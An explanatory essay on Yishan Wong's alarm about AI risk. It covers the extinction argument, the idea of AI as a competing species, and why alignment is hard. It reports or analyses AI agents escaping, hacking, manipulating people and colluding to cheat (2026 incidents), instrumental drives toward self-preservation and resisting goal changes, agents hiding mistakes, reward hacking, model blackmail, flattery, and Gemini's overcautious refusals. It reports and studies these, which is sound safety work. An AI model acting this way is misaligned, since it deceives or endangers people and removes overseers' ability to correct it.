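# Yishan Wong on AI as a new intelligent species

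## Who is Yishan Wong, and what has he said about AI risk?

Yishan Wong is an American engineer and entrepreneur who ran the discussion site Reddit from 2012 to 2014 and now runs Terraformation, a company that restores forests to slow climate change. On X (formerly Twitter), he has argued that people should take the risk from advanced AI seriously. He sides with writers who expect advanced AI to cause human extinction unless AI companies change course. One way to explain their worry is to describe advanced AI as a new intelligent species rather than a new tool. Most of the reasoning behind that comparison comes from other people.

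### Career

Wong studied computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and graduated in 2001, just after the dotcom bubble burst. He took a job at PayPal, then a startup, and worked there while the industry shed some 200,000 jobs (Royle, 2023, *Reddit's former CEO on surviving Silicon Valley's dotcom crash*). He managed engineers at PayPal until 2005, then worked at Facebook until 2010. Wong is a member of what the press calls the PayPal Mafia, a group of early PayPal employees, many of whom went on to found or fund other technology companies.

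Wong became Reddit's chief executive in 2012. Users supply nearly all of the site's content, and under Wong, Reddit's policy was not to ban legal content, even content he condemned. He left in November 2014, after the board declined to support his plan to move the office from San Francisco to nearby Daly City. He founded Terraformation in 2020 and writes a newsletter, AskYishan.

Wong is a technologist and commentator, not an alignment researcher (someone who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend), so his agreement with a technical argument adds little technical evidence for it. His experience is more relevant to how software companies behave when a competitor is close behind them. He has managed engineers at two fast-growing companies and run a third, which gives him a better basis than most people for guessing whether AI companies would slow down on their own, but not for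 judging what goals a training process would produce.

### From career advice to extinction

His earlier remarks on AI were optimistic. In April 2023 he advised technology workers who feared for their jobs to move into the field. He told Royle that the excitement felt like a "hype train", but that large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) had far more value than anyone had yet extracted, and that people without technical training could build useful products with them. At the time, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and thousands of others were asking AI companies to pause development. Wong said that even a successful pause would leave the world with a decade's worth of innovation released in the previous few months.

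That judgement was about how much the technology could do, and it is consistent with his later pessimism, since the case for alarm also assumes that AI is very powerful. In 2024 he wrote a thread about Google's Gemini model. On 28 January 2025 he summarised his position on X, writing that he had heard no cogent argument against the canonical "doomer" argument and that his own view was closest to those of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Kat Woods.

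Woods co-founded Nonlinear, an AI-safety organisation, and campaigns online for a pause in AI development. Yudkowsky, the better known of the two, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades. He is about as pessimistic as anyone in the field. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on April Fool's Day 2022 Yudkowsky announced, only ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", on the grounds that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard.

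Wong's X posts survive mostly in excerpts, and the excerpt of this one gives his conclusion but breaks off before his reasons. He carefully concludes only that he had heard no good rebuttal, which is not the same as having a proof, and how much that should persuade anyone else depends on how widely he had looked. It is also not certain which argument he meant. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and critics regularly tell them that they are helping to destroy the world. Their reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), complains that they found no standard argument to answer, only a central figure, Yudkowsky. They chose to respond to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published in September 2025, as the closest thing to a canonical case.

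Wong could not have read that book in January 2025. *The Problem* (2025), by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, is a better guide to what he was endorsing. MIRI put this long essay on its website in February 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote it as an introduction for newcomers.

### The "doomer" argument

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to do what its makers and users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Unforeseen situations are the hard part, because a system can behave well in every test and still behave badly in a situation its makers never imagined. *Superintelligence* means an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. Bensinger and colleagues define it slightly more strictly, as an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. A program that is superhuman only at chess would not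 qualify under either definition.

The argument then runs in five steps.

1. **AI progress does not stop at the human level.** Nothing about human intelligence marks it as a maximum, and when people automate a mental task, computers usually end up doing it far better and faster than people can.
2. **A superintelligence would pursue goals.** This does not require feelings or consciousness. A chess program has no wish to win in the human sense, but whatever its opponent does, it finds moves that lead towards a win. Companies want AI that can finish long projects without supervision, and such a system has to keep steering towards a result when something gets in its way.
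3. **The goals would be the wrong ones.** Engineers do not write a goal into a modern AI system line by line. They adjust the system until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same well-scoring behaviour.
4. **A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.** Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computers, and with nobody in a position to interfere. Humans use those resources, and humans might interfere. The AI would not need to hate anyone.
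5. **So building one with present methods would probably kill everyone.** Bensinger and colleagues call human extinction "the expected outcome". They add that a sufficiently aggressive response from governments could still prevent it.

Very few people dispute that the conclusion would follow if the first four steps were certain, but those steps are uncertain. If a reader gives each one a probability of 80 per cent, assuming that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the reader would need to be nearly 99 per cent sure of every step. Yudkowsky has put the odds that a superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5 per cent, and Soares puts them above 95 per cent, so both men must regard each step as nearly certain.

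Many people accept the broad argument but put the risk lower. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three most cited living AI scientists, has said that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was above 50 per cent. Bensinger and colleagues quote both figures. They also cite a statement, signed by Hinton and many other senior researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone could sign that statement believing only that the risk is too large to ignore. Wong went well beyond that position when he named Yudkowsky as the person whose views are closest to his, though we can't infer a specific estimate from the comparison.

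Bensinger and colleagues support the first step partly with the board game Go. By their account, Go programs went within about a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge beyond the rules and overtook its champion predecessors after days of playing against itself. Go is a convenient example because it has exact rules and a computer can score every game, while running a company or a war offers neither. But the first step has held up well outside board games too. In a post marking a year since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) note that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own over many actions) were automating hours of programming work in 2025, and that by March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos,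 with hacking ability on the level of a nation state. It would now be hard to defend the view that AI will stall below human ability.

The same post offers evidence on the second and third steps. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and got onto the internet, and that in July they hacked other companies. In a similar incident involving Anthropic's AI, the agents manipulated people. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources and internet access. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August it emerged that matters were much worse than its first announcements had implied.

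These events are what one would expect if steps two and three were right. Nobody had asked for the break-ins, and the agents kept working towards a result by routes that their makers did not want. It is unclear whether the agents had lasting goals of their own or had only learned that cheating earns a high score. The third step is much more frightening if they had lasting goals. No incident with today's systems can directly test the fourth step, because it concerns an AI that humans would be unable to stop.

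This is roughly the point that critics dispute. Barnett and colleagues argue, as their title says, that the stories of doom are unfalsifiable. If current systems misbehave, believers count it as a warning, and if they behave well, believers can reply that the danger only begins with stronger systems. This complaint is reasonable about the fourth step but weaker about the first three, since the past two years could easily have gone differently and counted against them. Kraus, who reviewed the book for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, is milder. He thinks the case for doom depends on questions that nobody has yet settled, which is compatible with taking it very seriously. Both pieces appeared about ten months after Wong wrote that he had heard no cogent counterargument, so he was not judging either of them.

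### The 2027 forecast

On 12 January 2026, Wong posted that AGI in US labs was on track for 2027. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Some people would apply the term to existing systems while others would require much more, so his forecast will be hard to judge even after 2027 ends.

It is also a claim about timing, which is separate from the claim about danger, since someone can expect AGI next year and look forward to it. For someone who accepts the five steps, the date matters a great deal because it determines how long governments and researchers have to act. MIRI was less specific when it published its essay. Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

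Forecasters who work on the question full-time have since predicted a date close to Wong's. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario AI 2027, updated its predictions. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the group's consensus is that on the current path a "Superhuman AI Researcher", able to match the employees of an AI company, will arrive sometime in 2027. That is a narrower milestone than AGI, since such a system might be brilliant at machine learning and mediocre at much else. The group cares about it because an AI that can do AI research can help build its own successor, which can then build a better one. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could make the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence very short. The group says that if this happens, "we're in a very bad position".

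Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who responded to the update by estimating a chance of maybe 20 per cent that within a year misaligned AI will make normal life impossible, with people dead, enslaved, or caught up in a major war or the release of bioweapons. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Both estimates are far below Yudkowsky's, but his, unlike theirs, assumes that someone has built a superintelligence.

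Outside a small community, people mostly react to such estimates with disbelief. At a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked why activists who fear extinction have so little to do with those who protest against data centres, and the audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that inflates the apparent power of AI companies' products and draws attention away from more ordinary harms. Wennerberg does not accept that the safety researchers are insincere, and the charge would fit Wong poorly because his company plants trees. Wong's career makes him a somewhat unusual messenger. He comes from the industry's management and was telling people to go and work in AI in 2023, but less than two years later he was siding with the people who most want it to stop.

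## Would a new intelligent species compete with humans?

Wong does not call AI a species in any of his widely quoted posts, so the argument here comes from other people. One is Kat Woods, whom he named as close to his own views. She explained why she wanted AI development to slow down on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Concrete actions anyone can take to help improve AI safety* (July 2024). "We are creating a new species, essentially," she said. She had always thought it would be exciting to be alive when humans discovered intelligent life on another planet, and now people were building it instead. She also pointed out that humans are a superintelligent species compared with other animals, and that this has gone badly for those animals.

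Wong comes closest to evolutionary language in a 2024 remark that the internet giants are in "memetic competition" over AI. A meme, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's original sense, is an idea or habit that spreads because people copy it, much as a gene spreads through reproduction. Wong was talking about competition between companies, not between AI and people, but corporate competition matters a good deal to the species argument.

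### What the comparison claims

"Species" is a loose word here, since biologists usually define a species by which organisms can breed with each other, and software does not breed. The technology investor Elad Gil makes a common distinction between AI as a tool and AI as a life form. People might misuse a tool, or have to turn it off when it malfunctions. If AI eventually becomes a self-replicating, sentient digital life form, the danger is that it competes directly with humans. Sentience seems unnecessary for competition, though, since bacteria compete without it.

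An essay from CIRSD, a think tank on international relations, also calls AI an entirely new intelligent species. It criticizes debates about which country will win the AI race for treating AI as one more technology that humans use to compete with each other. Similarly, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, told the Wall Street Journal that machines that are far smarter than people and have "their own preservation goals" would be like a competitor to humanity, Fortune reported.

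AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues arguments about AI risk, sets out the reasoning in steps. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they are more cognitively capable, so when humans and animals want the same land, humans usually get it. If something with better cognitive abilities appeared, humans would lose control of the future in the same way, and AI will have those abilities. As a counterexample, the group notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not seem to have dominated them in any sense.

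The counterexample is a good one and shows what the steps are missing. An elephant gains almost nothing by getting rid of moths. Intelligence helps determine who wins a conflict, but a conflict also requires something that both sides want and cannot both have. There are two explanations of why AI would end up wanting what humans have, one that relies on natural selection and one that does not, and people often treat them as one.

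### Selection

Natural selection is the spread of heritable traits that make their bearers leave more copies. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) set out three conditions for it in *The Units of Selection*. Members of a population must differ in their traits, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in those traits. Any population that meets these conditions will evolve, whether or not its members have genes or bodies.

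Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied natural selection to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems differ because many developers build many versions. These differences affect how many copies of each system run, since one that does more work for less money wins more customers. New versions resemble old ones because developers keep the methods that worked.

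Hendrycks is mostly worried about which traits would spread. A company that makes its AI agents wait for human approval at every step may lose business to a company that doesn't. An agent that conceals its mistakes may look more reliable than one that admits them. A system will tend to last if a firm depends on it so heavily that nobody dares switch it off. After enough rounds of this selection, the surviving systems would be good at gaining and keeping influence, even if no developer had wanted that and no early system had that goal.

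Hendrycks's argument goes somewhat beyond Lewontin's conditions, which imply only that whatever gets copied will spread. Customers could reward honesty and obedience, and to some extent they do. His argument is strongest where the buyer can't see the bad trait, or where the trait harms someone other than the buyer.

### Instrumental convergence

The other explanation is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and survival. It does not require a population, copying or rivals. Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a capable goal-seeking system would try to improve itself, protect itself, acquire resources and prevent changes to its goals, unless its designers took care to counteract these tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out the usual version of the idea in *The Superintelligent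 Will*.

Suppose an AI has the goal of proving as many theorems as possible. It will prove none if somebody turns it off, and it will prove more with ten data centres than with one. If somebody gives it a different goal, it will prove fewer theorems, so the change is a loss by the standard of its present goal. The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants to cure diseases or maximise a company's profits. Bensinger and colleagues rely on such reasoning when they argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

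In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport quotes Yudkowsky's comparison for harm without hostility, in which people who build a skyscraper over an ant heap are not trying to kill the ants. Woods points out that humans are causing a mass extinction of other species because those species live on land that people can use for something else, even though many people are fond of animals and would rather not kill them.

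If selection is the main problem, building one well-behaved AI does not solve it, because a worse-behaved one can still outcompete it. An international agreement that ended the race between companies would help a great deal. If instrumental convergence is the main problem, one badly made AI is enough to cause harm, even if a careful company with no competitors built it. Both problems could exist, and each would then make the other worse.

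Instrumental convergence is also easy to overstate. It shows that power would be useful to an agent, but the agent can still decline to use it. A system with a small task and a deadline gains little from taking over a power station, and a system that cares about staying within its instructions has a reason to avoid doing so. The argument is most convincing for agents with open-ended goals and few scruples about how they achieve them. Current systems sometimes lack those scruples, as the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 showed.

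### When competitors can coexist

Even real competition does not always end in extinction. According to the ecological principle of *competitive exclusion*, two species that live on the same limited resources in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely. The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause demonstrated this in the 1930s with the single-celled organism *Paramecium*. When he grew two species together on the same food, one died out. In another pairing, both survived because they fed on different things in different parts of the tube.

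The standard mathematical model of this is a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁)/K₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which they change. Each r is how fast a species grows when it has plenty of room. Each K is a species' carrying capacity, the number its environment can support when the other species is absent. The competition coefficient a₁₂ measures how much one member of species 2 crowds species 1, compared with one more member of species 1. A coefficient of 0 means that species 2 does not crowd species 1, and 1 means that a member of species 2 takes up as much room as a member of species 1.

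In a made-up example, K₁ is 100 and K₂ is 200, so species 2 can become more numerous, and both coefficients are 0.8. Once species 2 has grown to 200, it takes up as much of species 1's room as 160 members of species 1 would (0.8 × 200). There is only room for 100, so species 1 shrinks however few of its members are left, and it dies out.

Now let both coefficients be 0.4. The 200 members of species 2 take up only 80 places, which leaves some room. Species 1 can recover from low numbers, and the two populations settle where both growth rates are zero:

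N₁ = (K₁ − a₁₂K₂)/(1 − a₁₂a₂₁) = (100 − 80)/(1 − 0.16) ≈ 24

Species 2 settles at about 190. Species 1 survives with a quarter of the population it would have had alone. Many people would not consider this a good outcome if species 1 were humanity.

In this example species 1 survives only if a₁₂K₂ is less than K₁, so a₁₂ has to be below 0.5. The growth rates do not appear in that condition, so a faster-growing competitor would bring the outcome sooner without changing who survives. The outcome does depend on the competitor's carrying capacity. If K₂ rose from 200 to 250, species 1 would die out even with the lower coefficient of 0.4. A population of AI systems could raise its own carrying capacity by building more power stations and data centres, so a modest overlap with humans that was harmless at first could become fatal later.

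The model leaves out laws, planning and deliberate cooperation, so it can't forecast anything about AI. It does show that "a smarter species would replace us" is incomplete without some estimate of how much the two species need the same things.

### How much do humans and AI need the same things?

People and AI currently compete fairly little for physical resources, at least directly. People need food, water and somewhere to live, while AI needs chips, electricity and cooling, though both use land and energy.

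The overlap in work is much larger, and it matters because most people buy their food with wages. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid humans to do. The best agent at the time produced work at least as good as the professional's on only 2.5 per cent of the projects, though agents have become much more capable since.

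On some narrower tasks, AI had already caught up with skilled people. In *Into the mist*, Jack Clark describes a hiring test at Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded. Applicants have to make code run faster on a simulated chip, and more than 1,000 people have taken the test. Given the same time limit, Claude Opus 4 beat most of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the strongest. Anthropic had to redesign the test. People with unlimited time could still do better than the model, and the test covers only work done on a computer, so the results are little evidence about jobs like nursing or plumbing. But they do show AI becoming able to do work that companies hire people for, rather than settling into a separate niche.

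Toby Walsh, who has worked on AI for 40 years, is less worried. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* (2025), he offers chess as a reassuring example. After Garry Kasparov lost to a computer, he described sensing "a new kind of intelligence across the table". But human chess did not suffer. Computers now coach amateurs and have shown players new ways to play. Walsh thinks intelligent people overestimate the importance of intelligence.

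He is right about chess, but chess players have unusual protection. Spectators want to watch humans play, and tournaments forbid computer help, so a grandmaster does not have to compete with a program for prize money. In the model, these rules hold the competition coefficient near zero. Some other occupations may have the same protection, especially where customers care who does the work, but accountants probably have less of it because their clients mostly want correct accounts.

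### People decide which systems to copy

Probably the most natural objection to calling AI a species is that people control whether it reproduces. Animals breed without permission, but AI systems run on hardware that people own, and people choose which models to train, copy and retire. In a related objection, Xie argues in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them* that AI cannot replace humans because it is a small part of the wider system of human automation. Xie still fears AI, because it can work out how to reach an end but cannot judge whether the end is worth reaching, and people may destroy themselves by misusing it.

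*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known reply to the point about human choice. It argues that people would go on making the decisions for a long time, but under pressure that leaves them few options. A manager who refuses to replace staff with cheaper AI loses customers to one who makes the switch. A government that holds back fears falling behind a rival that doesn't. Together, these human decisions hand more and more of the economy to AI, without any system having to plot or rebel.

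In *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI*, Otchere (2026) blames the same kind of pressure from an environmentalist's point of view, describing a few members of the technology elite gambling with humanity's future, without its consent, in pursuit of growth. Wong's remark about memetic competition also fits here if he meant that each company was adopting AI partly because the others had, with the market selecting among them.

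Human control over copying may also be weaker than it looks. In early February 2026, Clark described Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents, as the first example of an "agent ecology" that combined scale with real-world messiness. He said it had tens of thousands of agents, while earlier demonstrations had mostly used tens or hundreds. He expected that once open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were good enough to support such agents, companies would no longer be able to control them through their own platforms. The agents would then spread according to how much computing power was available.

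Clark mentions a post about how it feels for an agent to change identities, after its underlying model switched from Claude 4.5 Opus to Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so some agents were already running on software that no company could recall. The post also makes it unclear what counts as an individual organism in the species comparison, since the agent kept its account while something like its brain was replaced. Clark notes that agents could use a site like Moltbook as a shared notepad to influence new agents that arrive with no history. Habits could then pass between agents without anyone training a new model, which would be memetic inheritance in Dawkins's sense.

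Still, people had set these agents up and could in principle stop paying for the computers. Moltbook shows that AI systems can spread with little supervision, but not that they can maintain themselves when people want them gone.

### Could humans live by trading with it?

Economists have a different reason to doubt that the stronger party would displace the weaker. The principle of comparative advantage holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The stronger party has limited time, so it gains most by concentrating on what it does especially well and paying the weaker party to do the rest.

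The principle is correct, but it does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that an AI worker does in one hour what takes a person ten. If AI workers are scarce and cost $500 an hour to hire, an employer can pay the person up to $50 an hour for the same work. If companies then build so many data centres that an AI worker costs only $1 an hour, the most the person can earn is 10 cents an hour. Nobody can live on that, even though the person is as skilled as before and trade still technically benefits both sides.

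Horses went through something like this. The United States had more than 20 million horses in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. They could pull a cart as well as ever, but for most purposes the work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

Unlike horses, people can own the machines. Someone with shares in AI companies, or a vote in a country that taxes them, could live well without a wage. The disagreement is over whether this would last. Kulveit and colleagues think that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI filled all those roles, people would still legally have property and votes, but institutions would have less reason to enforce those rights. This could take decades, and a society that saw it coming could try to prevent it. Still, the trade argument relies on institutions outside the market.

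People usually cite the Neanderthals here. No single leader directed early *Homo sapiens* against them, fighting was dangerous for both sides, and peaceful exchange was presumably possible. The Neanderthals died out anyway, though many people alive today carry a small amount of their DNA. Researchers still disagree about how much of the extinction was due to *Homo sapiens* killing or displacing them, and how much to their small numbers and a changing climate. Their extinction is therefore weak evidence that AI would do the same to humans, but it suggests that the danger of conflict and the lack of a unified enemy are not enough to keep the weaker side alive.

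Neanderthals also had no say in what *Homo sapiens* would be like, whereas AI developers can shape AI, so it may be better to think of AI as an offspring species than as a rival from elsewhere. Offspring can push their parents aside or look after them in old age. If developers could reliably train an AI to care about people, or even just to follow orders from someone decent, its greater abilities would be very good news.

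## Why would such an AI be hard to align?

Wong's best-known argument about AI going wrong began with ridiculous pictures from Google's chatbot, Gemini. Google added an image generator to Gemini at the start of February 2024, and within three weeks users on X were sharing its pictures of black Founding Fathers, a woman as pope, and a dark-skinned soldier from Nazi-era Germany. It often refused requests for pictures of white people. Conservative commentators accused Google of bias, and Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024).

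The trouble came from a step that users could not see. Gemini rewrote their requests to make the pictures more varied, as Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* explained. According to Pirate Wires' *Google's Culture of Fear*, Gemini sent each request to a smaller language model used only to reword it in line with Google's diversity rules. Google did this because image generators tend to draw the most common version of whatever someone asks for, and they learn from collections of pictures in which, for example, most doctors are men. Extra words about ethnicity are harmless in a request for a picture of someone walking a dog, but they make a picture of a German soldier in 1943 historically inaccurate.

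On 23 February, Wong wrote on X that people arguing about whether Google was "woke" had missed a "much, MUCH bigger problem". Benzinga's *Google's Gemini Debacle Is Bigger Than 'Woke' Squabbles, Former Reddit CEO Says* reports that he compared Gemini to the robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Newport's *Why Can't We Tame AI* summarises the three laws those robots obey. They must not hurt humans, must follow orders unless that breaks the first law, and must preserve themselves unless that breaks either of the others. In the kind of story Wong had in mind, the robots do something frightening and people panic, but the robots turn out to have been following their programming. In later novels they develop a "Zeroth Law", which puts humanity as a whole above any single person. Wong recalled that they then conclude it would be a good idea to irradiate the whole planet so that people leave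 and colonise the galaxy.

Wong assumed that Google had never meant its AI to draw a diverse set of Nazis. He argued that this made the problem worse, because a company that produces absurd pictures by accident does not fully control its product and cannot simply stop.

### Poor testing or a hard problem?

The obvious reply is that Google tested the feature badly. Asking it for a few historical figures before the launch would have revealed the fault. Pirate Wires, citing people close to the project, reports that the team had received a warning about it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better launch processes, more evaluations and more red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), which suggests that Google thought it had skipped some checks.

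Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, discussed Wong's thread that same month in *The Gemini Incident Continues*. He agreed that the fault was easy to predict and reduce. The text model could already judge whether variety suited a request, so Google could have used it to check each request first. Mowshowitz suspected that he and one engineer could, in a day, build a version that worked about 99 per cent of the time. He said it would be incredibly hard to build one that worked 99.99 per cent of the time, even against users trying to trick it.

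Mowshowitz still thought Wong was right about what mattered. A safety technique has to work as a real company applies it, and Google had been hurrying to catch up with OpenAI. Other readers objected that somebody at Google had wanted these results. Mowshowitz suspected that Google had failed to foresee some mixture of the pictures and the outrage, and he found none of the possibilities comforting. He advised against trusting any plan for handling much more powerful AI if it depends on large companies avoiding stupid mistakes.

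That is a good argument about companies, but it does not show that alignment is technically hard. If a rewriting program adds the words it was built to add, its makers control it and have given it a bad rule. Albergotti (2024), in *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma*, comes closer to the technical claim when he writes that the models' size and complexity make fine control over their outputs extremely challenging.

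Google's account contains a better example for Wong than the widely mocked pictures. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes of the failure. Google's tuning had not allowed for requests where variety makes no sense, and the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and was refusing harmless requests. Google had tuned it to avoid violent pictures, sexual pictures and depictions of real people, but it had apparently learned a much broader caution that nobody wanted. The fault was minor and fixable, but it is the kind that worries alignment researchers. Unlike the makers of Asimov's robots, who gave them their laws, the makers of a trained system can't be sure that it learned the rule they had in mind.

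### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares support this worry with the example of natural selection, the only process known to have produced minds as capable as ours. Natural selection favoured our ancestors according to their *inclusive fitness*, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies that relatives carry. A child carries half of a parent's genes and a niece about a quarter of her aunt's, so by this measure two nieces count for as much as one child.

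Selecting for something doesn't reliably produce minds that want it. Evolution selected humans for inclusive fitness, but almost nobody cares about it above everything else. Biologists only worked out the concept in the 1960s, and people who understand it still use contraception. A man who wanted to maximise his inclusive fitness would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and very few men do.

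People instead have desires that used to lead to surviving children, such as those for sex, company and rich food. Yudkowsky's favourite example is ice cream. Our ancestors benefited from liking sugar, salt and fat, which they found in foods like honey and cooked gazelle. Nothing in their world combined all three as ice cream does. Once people could make it, many preferred it to the foods that had shaped their tastes.

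The same thing could happen to an AI. Training that rewards good answers could make it care about the people it is helping, or about something that merely went along with high scores. It would behave the same way in either case until it had options it never had during training, as humans did once they invented contraception. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

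The human case is good evidence that a mismatch can happen, but weaker evidence that a mismatch must be disastrous. There are more than eight billion people, so humans have done extremely well so far by the standard of inclusive fitness, without caring about it. But birth rates in most rich countries are now too low to keep the population steady, and people have had reliable contraception for only a few generations.

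The evolutionary argument is central to Yudkowsky's case, and Wong has said his views are close to Yudkowsky's. But Wong does not make the argument in any of his widely quoted posts, and his own example of rules going wrong comes from Asimov.

### Is training anything like evolution?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks the comparison provides roughly no information about how hard alignment is. He put the chance of doom at around 5 per cent when he wrote *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a reply to a podcast interview.

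His main objection is that evolution and AI training adjust different things. Evolution changes the genome, which determines how a brain learns and which experiences it finds rewarding. People learn most of their knowledge and values during their lifetime, and their children do not inherit them. AI training changes the *weights*, the numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the network's score, adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it, and repeats this a huge number of times. The closest human equivalent to weights is the pattern of connections between brain cells, which evolution hardly changes directly.

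Barnett and colleagues make the same objection. They point out that the human genome would fit into less than a gigabyte, while a brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genome is too small to encode a person's opinions.

Pope therefore explains our taste for ice cream differently. Evolution gave people brains that find sugar and fat rewarding. A modern person eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and wants more. Our ancestors never went through that training, so they and we are like two systems trained on different data, which naturally want different things. That is different from a single AI behaving well in training and badly afterwards. The lesson Pope draws is simply not to reward an AI for bad actions.

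He also points out that no early human had the concept of inclusive fitness, so evolution could not have favoured people who valued it. An AI trained on human writing will have a concept of what people value, and training can then attach its goals to that concept. Pope compares evolution's task to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can influence only the shape of the fuselage at takeoff.

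Pope is probably right about the mechanism, so nobody should estimate the probability of disaster from the history of human desire. But his remedy depends on recognising bad actions. Someone who can't tell a working program from one rigged to pass its tests will reward both. Pope concedes that avoiding such rewards is not easy, partly because companies often train with a learned scoring system without knowing exactly what it rewards. His point about concepts also raises a problem, because an AI that can learn what people value can also learn what its grader rewards, and during training the same behaviour nearly always satisfies both.

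Barnett and colleagues think that raising a child is a better comparison than evolution. They write that if you raise someone in a culture where everybody thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, you can predict with high reliability that the person will come to agree. That is true, but medieval merchants who had grown up with the Christian ban on lending at interest invented contracts that disguised the interest. Over several centuries, as lending became more profitable, most of Christian Europe dropped the ban. Upbringing did instill the value in individuals, but the value weakened once people had strong reasons and new ways to get around it.

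### Breeding for tameness

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, has suggested that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders deliberately select for the traits they want. He argues that if people carefully bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, the results would quite likely be both, at least across the range of abilities that humans have now. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme, it might not break down until far beyond that range.

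A Soviet experiment shows how well this can work, since it produced foxes that were tame and not just hiding their aggression. In 1959 Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms, choosing parents only for how calmly they behaved around people. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the project, reported in 1999 that 18 per cent of the pups in the tenth generation belonged to the tamest class, which sought out human contact and licked people as dogs do. By the twentieth generation the share was 35 per cent, and by the time she wrote it was between 70 and 80 per cent.

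People who share Yudkowsky's view reply that breeders start with a known creature. A fox already has a fox's instincts, and a few dozen generations of breeding can only move it so far from there. Training shapes an AI from an almost blank start, and it puts pressure only on what the engineers measure. Tigers show how much such narrow pressure can leave open. Their bright orange coats are hard for deer to see in green undergrowth, because deer cannot easily tell orange from green, but the pressure to hide from deer did not make tigers hard for humans to see. Even dog breeders, who know their animal well, got breathing problems along with the flat faces they wanted in pugs and bulldogs.

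Breeders have much weaker tools than engineers, though. They can choose which dogs have puppies, while engineers can show a network billions of examples of exactly what they want. Nobody could breed a dog to speak fluent English. Training also seems to favour fairly simple patterns that fit the data, so the result isn't a random pick from all the strange minds that would pass the tests. This makes the danger easier to investigate, because it then depends mainly on whether the simplest way to score well is also what the engineers intended.

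### What real models have done

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares give almost no evidence from real AI systems. The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists six kinds of misbehaviour as signs of alien drives, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, antisemitic posts by xAI's Grok and extreme flattery by ChatGPT after an update. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are rare and "distinctly human". They are right that "alien" is the wrong word, since systems trained on human writing often misbehave in human ways. But a superintelligence with the drives of an ordinary blackmailer would still be extremely dangerous.

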